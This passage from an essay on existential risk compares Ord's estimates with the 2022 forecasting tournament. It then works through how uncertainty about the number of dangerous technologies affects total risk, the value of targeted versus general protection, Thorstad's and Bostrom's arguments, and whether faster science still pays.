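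This is a strong argument against a high probability of extinction, but Ord's figure also covers a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and a pathogen might cause that while killing far fewer people. The last two factors are also open to doubt. A pathogen that met Fodor's first three conditions would be extraordinarily dangerous, and somebody might have designed it to defeat the usual defences. If the two responses each had a 50 per cent chance of failing, the result would rise 25-fold, to 1 in 20,000. Raising the first factor from 1 to 10 per cent as well would make it 1 in 2,000. That is still far below Ord's figure, so no single one of these guesses explains the disagreement.

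Fodor says that nobody should take his numbers very seriously, but he thinks his method is better because readers can see each step and challenge it. Ord gave no such breakdown for pandemics and acknowledges that reading his book wouldn't compel anyone to accept his figures. Fodor is right that visible steps make an estimate easier to check, but they don't make it more accurate. Multiplying many cautious-looking guesses can easily produce a number that is much too small.

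### What surveys ask

To get better estimates, the 2022 tournament had 169 people spend June to October making forecasts, writing down their reasons and trying to persuade each other. About half were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead. The rest were experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general.

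The organizers defined extinction as a fall in world population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. These definitions are easier to apply than "existential catastrophe", but they leave out a permanent tyranny that kills few people. The table compares the median forecasts of extinction with Ord's figures.

| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe in the next 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Specialists: extinction by 2100 |
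|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | No figure given here |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 3.3% | No separate question | No separate question |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 6% |

For catastrophes of any kind, the medians were 9 per cent among superforecasters and 20 per cent among experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes the two groups as furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI and closest on nuclear war. The ratios between their extinction estimates were almost the same, however, with specialists giving about eight times the superforecasters' figure for AI and about seven times for nuclear weapons.

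Ord and the superforecasters give similar estimates for nuclear weapons, although they answered different questions. For pathogens, Ord's estimate is more than 300 times as high as theirs. They also disagree about which danger is larger. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are much more dangerous than nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as pathogens to cause extinction.

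The blog post *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organizers hoped discussion would bring the two groups together, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. The groups disagreed about more than when AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, and specialists at 6 per cent, if AI that could replace human labour existed by 2070.

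Both groups' figures may be unreliable. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that a general attitude to danger may have influenced all three estimates. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a popular cause, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The wording of questions may also matter. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million when the organizers asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, but the tournament hadn't tested this.

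Forecasters stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the figures for AI are especially out of date. The institute later checked 38 short-range forecasts that could be scored by mid-2025, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. This result gives no reason to prefer either group's long-range estimates.

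The institute also ran a later exercise for people who disagreed about AI. Answering even the question that seemed most likely to bring them together would have closed only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 20. But their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous.

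### Reading a remainder

The tournament asked about the total risk separately from the named risks, so subtracting the named risks from the total might give the risk from everything else. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes is 1 per cent, and their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and non-anthropogenic causes add up to about 0.47 per cent. That leaves about 0.53 per cent, more than half of the total. For catastrophes, the total is 9 per cent and the named risks add up to about 8 per cent, which leaves only about an eighth of the total.

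Neither remainder measures how much risk people assigned to unnamed dangers, because medians don't add up as one person's probabilities should. Suppose three forecasters each give a different danger a probability of 1 per cent and the other two dangers zero. Each forecaster's total is 1 per cent, so the median total is 1 per cent. But each danger got zero from two of the three forecasters, so its median is zero. Subtracting the three medians from the median total leaves 1 per cent, although no forecaster thought there was any unnamed risk. The figures for pathogens also came from a separate survey that not everyone answered. To measure the unnamed risk, organizers would have to ask about it directly or work out each person's remainder before taking a median.

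Even a good estimate of the unforeseen risk wouldn't be an estimate of N. Ord's 1 in 30 could come from one unknown power that would certainly be fatal but has only a 1 in 30 chance of existing and being reached this century. It could also come from 34 independent powers that people are sure to reach, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, or from about 340 with a 1 in 10,000 chance each. Powers that humanity won't reach for another two hundred years don't affect the figure, however many there are.

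## What follows from not knowing the number

Someone who doesn't know N can still estimate the total risk by calculating the risk of existential catastrophe for each possible value of N, then averaging the results, weighted by how probable each value is. This estimate can be very different from the one they would get by using only the most likely value of N or its average.

### Why a single guess misleads

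Suppose that powers are independent and that each has a 20 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe. If there are N of them, the chance of surviving them all is 0.8^N. Now suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that N is zero and a 40 per cent chance that it is ten. The most likely number is zero, and a person who planned only for that would see no danger. But if N is ten, the chance of survival is only about 10.7 per cent. The overall chance of survival is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.107, or about 64 per cent. The risk is therefore about 36 per cent, more than twice Ord's 1 in 6, even though this person thinks there are probably no existential-scale powers.

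Confidently assuming that several technologies could cause an existential catastrophe can lead to the opposite error, overstating the risk. Suppose the number of such technologies, N, is equally likely to be zero or ten, and humanity has an independent 80 per cent chance of surviving each one. The average value of N is five, and if N were certain to be five, the chance of survival would be 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. The actual chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.107, or about 55 per cent, so using the average overstates the risk by more than 20 percentage points.

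The reason is that each power removes a fifth of the chance of survival that the others leave. The first lowers it by 20 percentage points, the second by 16, and the tenth by only 2.7. Going from five powers to none adds 67 points, whereas going from five to ten subtracts only 22. A function with this shape is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the curve. The average of a convex function's values is at least as high as its value at the average. So if the average of N stays the same, being unsure of N can't make survival less likely than being sure of it.

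This is reassuring only to someone who already expected several powers. For someone who moves from "certainly none" to "probably none, but possibly ten", the average of N rises from zero to four, and the risk rises from zero to 36 per cent.

The effect almost disappears when the total risk is small. Suppose each power has a chance p of 0.1 per cent of leading to catastrophe. If N is equally likely to be zero or ten, the risk is 0.498 per cent, and if N is certainly five, it is 0.499 per cent. Two catastrophes would hardly ever occur in the same future, so the risk is very nearly the average of N multiplied by p. People who are sure that the total risk is low can therefore estimate it from just p and the average of N.

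### Doubt about the dangers and differences between them

For a given average risk, differences between the powers lower the overall chance of survival. Doubt about how many powers there are has the opposite effect. Two powers that each have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe leave a 64 per cent chance of survival. If one is harmless and the other has a 40 per cent chance, the average is the same but the chance of survival is only 60 per cent. This is because the overall chance is the product of the chances of surviving each power, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal.

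The two effects are easy to confuse because people may say that p "varies" in both cases. Each row of the table has ten powers, with an average p of 20 per cent.

| What people believe about the ten powers | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Each has a 20 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe | 10.7% |
| Five have no chance and five have a 40 per cent chance | 7.8% |
| Each is equally likely to have no chance or a 40 per cent chance, independently of the others | 10.7% |
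| Either all ten have no chance or all ten have a 40 per cent chance, with equal odds | 50.3% |

Doubt makes a large difference only when it is about something that affects many powers at once, such as whether defence generally keeps up with attack. Separate doubts about each power, as in the third row, have no effect on the total.

Sotos overlooks this distinction in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. He says that allowing P, each person's yearly chance of destroying civilization, to vary around its average would lower the chance of survival, so the short lifetimes he calculates are the best case for a given average. That is true if P varies between people, as in his extreme example, where one person learns the skills in order to end civilization and everybody else's restraint makes no difference. But uncertainty about a P that everyone shares raises the chance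 of survival. With his 180,000 biologists and a P of one in ten million, civilization has a 50 per cent chance of lasting 39 years. If the shared P is instead equally likely to be zero or two in ten million, the chance rises to 62.5 per cent.

### One danger or all of them

The value of N also affects which kind of protection does more good. Suppose again that each power has a 20 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe. A government could try to eliminate one of them, or it could improve general defences and halve p for all of them. The table shows how many percentage points each policy would add to humanity's chance of survival.

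| N | Eliminating one power | Halving p for every power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 17 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 24 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 4.1 |

If there is only one power, targeted work that eliminates it does twice as much good as general protection that halves every risk. If there are ten, general protection does about nine times as much good as eliminating one, because humanity still has to survive the other nine. If there are 30, even halving every risk leaves humanity with less than an even chance of survival. For an even chance, p would have to fall to about 2.3 per cent.

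Someone who thinks N is equally likely to be one or ten should expect to gain about 11 percentage points from eliminating one power and about 17 from halving every p. General protection also covers powers that nobody has imagined, which targeted work can't do except by luck. A targeted programme might also eliminate a candidate that was never dangerous, which would add no protection.

These figures assume that the powers are equally dangerous and that the two policies cost the same. Suppose instead that one power has a 50 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe and nine others have 1 per cent each. Eliminating the large risk adds about 46 percentage points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 26 from halving every p. So a large N favours general protection only if the risk is fairly evenly spread. Halving every p might also be far more expensive than eliminating one power,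 because it would have to work against laboratories, armies and machines.

Some policies that sound general achieve much less than they seem to. For example, Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization might cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. If all ten powers were of that kind, such a cut would lower each p from 20 per cent to between 18 and 19 per cent. The chance of survival would rise by 1.4 to 3 percentage points, about as much as from eliminating a single power.

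Bostrom is more hopeful about changing motives when only a few states have a dangerous capability. The ability to strike first safely would be much less alarming if the rival states felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Screening laboratory staff could also help in the first years after a discovery, while only specialists can use it.

### When the other dangers are large

If the other nine powers will probably cause a catastrophe anyway, eliminating the tenth achieves little. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar argument about future centuries in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He argues that a high existential risk makes it harder to defend the claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value because of all the future lives at stake. Many people believe both that the risk is very high and that reducing it has this value.

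*High risk, low reward* takes its simplest model from Ord. The model assumes that each century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and has the same value, v, if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. The future is worth four times as much as one century if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, with later risks unchanged, is worth a tenth of v, whatever r is. When r is high, a tenth of it is a larger amount, but the future it protects is likely to be shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. By contrast, cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points does a hundredth as much good if r is 20 per cent as it does if r is 0.2 per cent.

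Lasting protection is worth more. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, cutting the risk by 10 per cent in every future century is worth about 0.56v, and cutting it by 90 per cent is worth 45v, which is 81 times as much for a cut nine times as large. This is a reason to prefer lasting, general protection, but Thorstad doubts that anything people do now will greatly change the risk in the distant future.

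His argument has an important exception, which he calls the time of perils hypothesis, that risk may be high now but fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Suppose risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.01 per cent a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 160v. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only about 0.1v, because humanity will almost certainly not survive long enough to reach the safer period.

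Thorstad thinks the evidence for this hypothesis is weak. New technology is the main reason to think that risk is high now, and future technology will probably be more powerful. People who hope that humanity will become wiser rarely explain how wisdom would reduce the risk a thousandfold. Thorstad takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's model more seriously. In it, richer societies spend more on safety because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. But in the model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who expect a high risk blame technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they rarely do.

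In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad shows that the cost-effectiveness of reducing one existential risk can depend heavily on the size of the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce biological risk by 1 per cent. In one of their estimates, it cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved, assuming humanity would otherwise last a million years. When Thorstad included the other existential risks, the cost stayed at $18 to $50 if the total risk was 1 per cent a century, but rose to between $7,100 and $20,000 if it was 20 per cent, far above the roughly $100 he gives for the best global health charities.

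These figures assume that the programme reduces biological risk in every future century. If it reduces risk only in this century, the cost is at least $35,000 if the total risk is 20 per cent, and at least $1,800 if it is 1 per cent. The cost therefore depends on how long the protection lasts as well as on how dangerous everything else is.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find a similar effect in an economic model. A risk of extinction makes people more impatient, so a greater threat gives them less incentive to invest in preventing it. Growiec and Prettner think this may help explain why humanity spends too little on preventing pandemics and other catastrophes. Their result describes people's incentives and doesn't show that spending less is wise.

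### Replies to Thorstad

*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that Thorstad's calculations depend too much on the assumption that risk is constant. Some dangers may be transitions that humanity has to survive only once, and others may turn out not to exist. If superintelligence is impossible, for instance, it poses no risk in any century. The paper also notes that most catastrophes would leave survivors, whose lives current policies could still improve.

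Uncertainty about the yearly risk has the same effect as uncertainty about N. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the yearly figure is at least ten times too high. A rate ten times lower, 0.01 per cent, gives about a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the two chances of survival, which gives about 18 per cent. Averaging the rates first would give 0.4 per cent.

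*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of the favourable time of perils described earlier, in which cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v. The expected value of the cut is then about 8v, even if the cut is worth only 0.1v otherwise. So Thorstad's argument can't succeed just by showing that a time of perils is unlikely. But the reply acknowledges that the 5 per cent is a subjective judgement. If the chance were one in 10,000, it would add less than 0.02v, and Thorstad would be right for practical purposes.

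### Protection against everything

If there may be many dangerous technologies that nobody has imagined, people need protection that doesn't depend on knowing what they are. Bostrom's general solution combines very effective policing with effective global governance. He rejects a general halt to technological development because it would have to stop nearly all invention everywhere. A halt that left humanity permanently stagnant would itself be an existential catastrophe.

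Bostrom presents his argument as one reason for these changes, not a conclusive one, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. The powers he describes are narrower than "world government" suggests. Police would need to suppress only what nearly everyone condemns, and global institutions would need to settle only disputes that could otherwise devastate civilization. But he adds that, as far as this argument goes, a single superpower strong enough to impose its will on everyone in an emergency would also suffice.

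He concedes that there are other serious dangers besides the capture of a world government. Surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion and let an intolerant majority persecute people who live differently. People who think everything they say is being recorded may become timid and conventional.

One response is that governments should wait to build such a surveillance system until they can clearly see a specific danger. Bostrom replies that this could be too late. Decades of effort produced only limited nuclear disarmament, even though eliminating most nuclear weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars and reduced an obvious danger. A reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days.

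He suggests that governments could build the system in advance, leave it mostly unused, and require several independent bodies to give permission before anyone switched it on. He admits that this would still risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", but thinks that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He expects that the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after terrorists had destroyed a few cities.

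How much risk of tyranny is worth accepting depends on what people believe about N. Suppose that N is either zero or ten, that each power has a 20 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, and that surveillance would halve that chance but might itself lead to permanent tyranny.

- If the chance that N is ten is 10 per cent, surveillance makes an existential catastrophe less likely only if the chance of tyranny is below about 2.6 per cent.
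- If the chance that N is ten is 40 per cent, the limit is about 13 per cent.
- If N is certainly ten, the limit is about 69 per cent.

A 5 per cent chance of tyranny would therefore be much too high in the first case and easily worth accepting in the third. Someone who has no idea which case is closer to the truth can't use that ignorance to justify surveillance or to rule it out. These limits also count only existential catastrophes, so they leave out the loss of freedom people would suffer even if the system worked perfectly.

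In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would carry a high risk of disaster. States caused the events that came closest to killing 15 per cent of the world's people, which is Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests, for example, may have killed more than 10 per cent. A global surveillance state would have to crush dissent to stay in power, and would have reason to suppress any technology that might strengthen its rivals. Tabarrok also objects that Bostrom confuses the ability to solve a problem with the will to solve it. Many governments could reduce pollution within their own borders but subsidize fossil fuels instead.

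This is a good reply to anyone who assumes a world government would use its powers well. It is weaker against the claim that N might be large, because ordinary governments could also fail if many uncontrolled powers appeared. Tabarrok's alternative depends on antidotes arriving in time, and nobody knows whether they would.

### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

There is more agreement on measures for particular fields. Bostrom suggests better tracking of laboratory materials, background checks for staff, protection for whistleblowers, and stricter checks on the customers of biotechnology suppliers. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody would need their own synthesis machine. He warns that such measures protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only temporarily. Tabarrok accepts that moderate international policing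 could reduce the most obvious risks, and notes that agreements and monitoring have restrained the spread of nuclear weapons.

These measures are targeted, but one may cover many technologies. Monitoring DNA synthesis would affect thousands of possible pathogens. If it removed most of the danger from all of them, it would do much more good than eliminating one pathogen out of ten.

Bostrom also supports differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people eventually develop every technology, it helps if the defences come first. He would discourage work on biological weapons and on ways for individuals to alter the climate, and encourage outbreak monitoring, better air filters and ways to detect secret weapons programmes. Outbreak monitoring and air filters are useful against many pathogens, including some that nobody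 has thought of. But he acknowledges that this strategy can't solve a problem in which attack keeps a permanent advantage over defence.

Tabarrok thinks individual researchers should choose their projects with such effects in mind, but he distrusts governments that try to choose for everyone. Regulation may slow protective technologies along with dangerous ones. It may also restrain the wrong people. If the United Nations banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies that wanted it for power stations would probably obey, while North Korea might not. He would rather governments fund useful technologies than ban dangerous ones, because a mistaken grant does less harm than a mistaken ban.

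In the 1955 essay quoted earlier, von Neumann predicted that any separation of useful from harmful subjects would probably fail within a decade. A delay of a few years may help if a defence is close, but is of little use if the defence is 50 years away.

### Whether faster science still pays

Another option is to change the speed of science as a whole. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) compares the benefits of faster science with the harm it might do by bringing dangerous advances in biology sooner. In his preferred model, leaving out these dangers, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Most of the benefit comes from better health and higher incomes.

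Clancy then supposes that at some point it becomes much easier to engineer deadly viruses, and the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe jumps. Faster science brings forward both the benefits and this dangerous period. If civilization is certain to survive, science is still worth accelerating as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15 per cent of people a year, or about 12 million in a world of eight billion. The forecasts from the 2022 tournament, which Clancy considers the best available, imply a much lower toll.

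The possibility of civilization ending makes the answer much less clear. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, if the experts are right, faster science does more harm than good whenever the future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. That threshold would be far higher under the superforecasters' forecasts, at about 14,000 years if it rises in proportion as the risk falls. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

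Even the experts' forecasts wouldn't settle whether faster science is worthwhile if it also shortened the dangerous period. Clancy takes seriously the possibility that science will eventually produce good defences, in which case it might be better to reach them sooner. Artificial intelligence might also produce the defences without academic biology, and it would then be better for biology not to create the danger first. The model covers only biological dangers, so it can't show whether faster science is worthwhile once every technology that could cause a catastrophe is included.

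Thorstad's simple model gives a rough idea of how those other dangers might affect Clancy's answer. If the total risk is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth 400 years of current welfare. That is above the 100-year threshold for the experts' forecasts, so they would still count against faster science. The superforecasters' forecasts would favour faster science, because their threshold is far higher, at 14,000 years.

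With the superforecasters' threshold, the future is valuable enough to count against faster science only if the total risk is below about 0.7 per cent a century. The blog post *x risk agnosticism* gives roughly 0.1 to 5 per cent as a reasonable range for this century. If the risk stayed the same in later centuries, the future would be worth about 99,900 years of current welfare at the lower figure and 1,900 at the higher one. A person who accepted the superforecasters' estimate of biological risk could therefore favour or oppose faster science, depending on how large they thought the other risks were.
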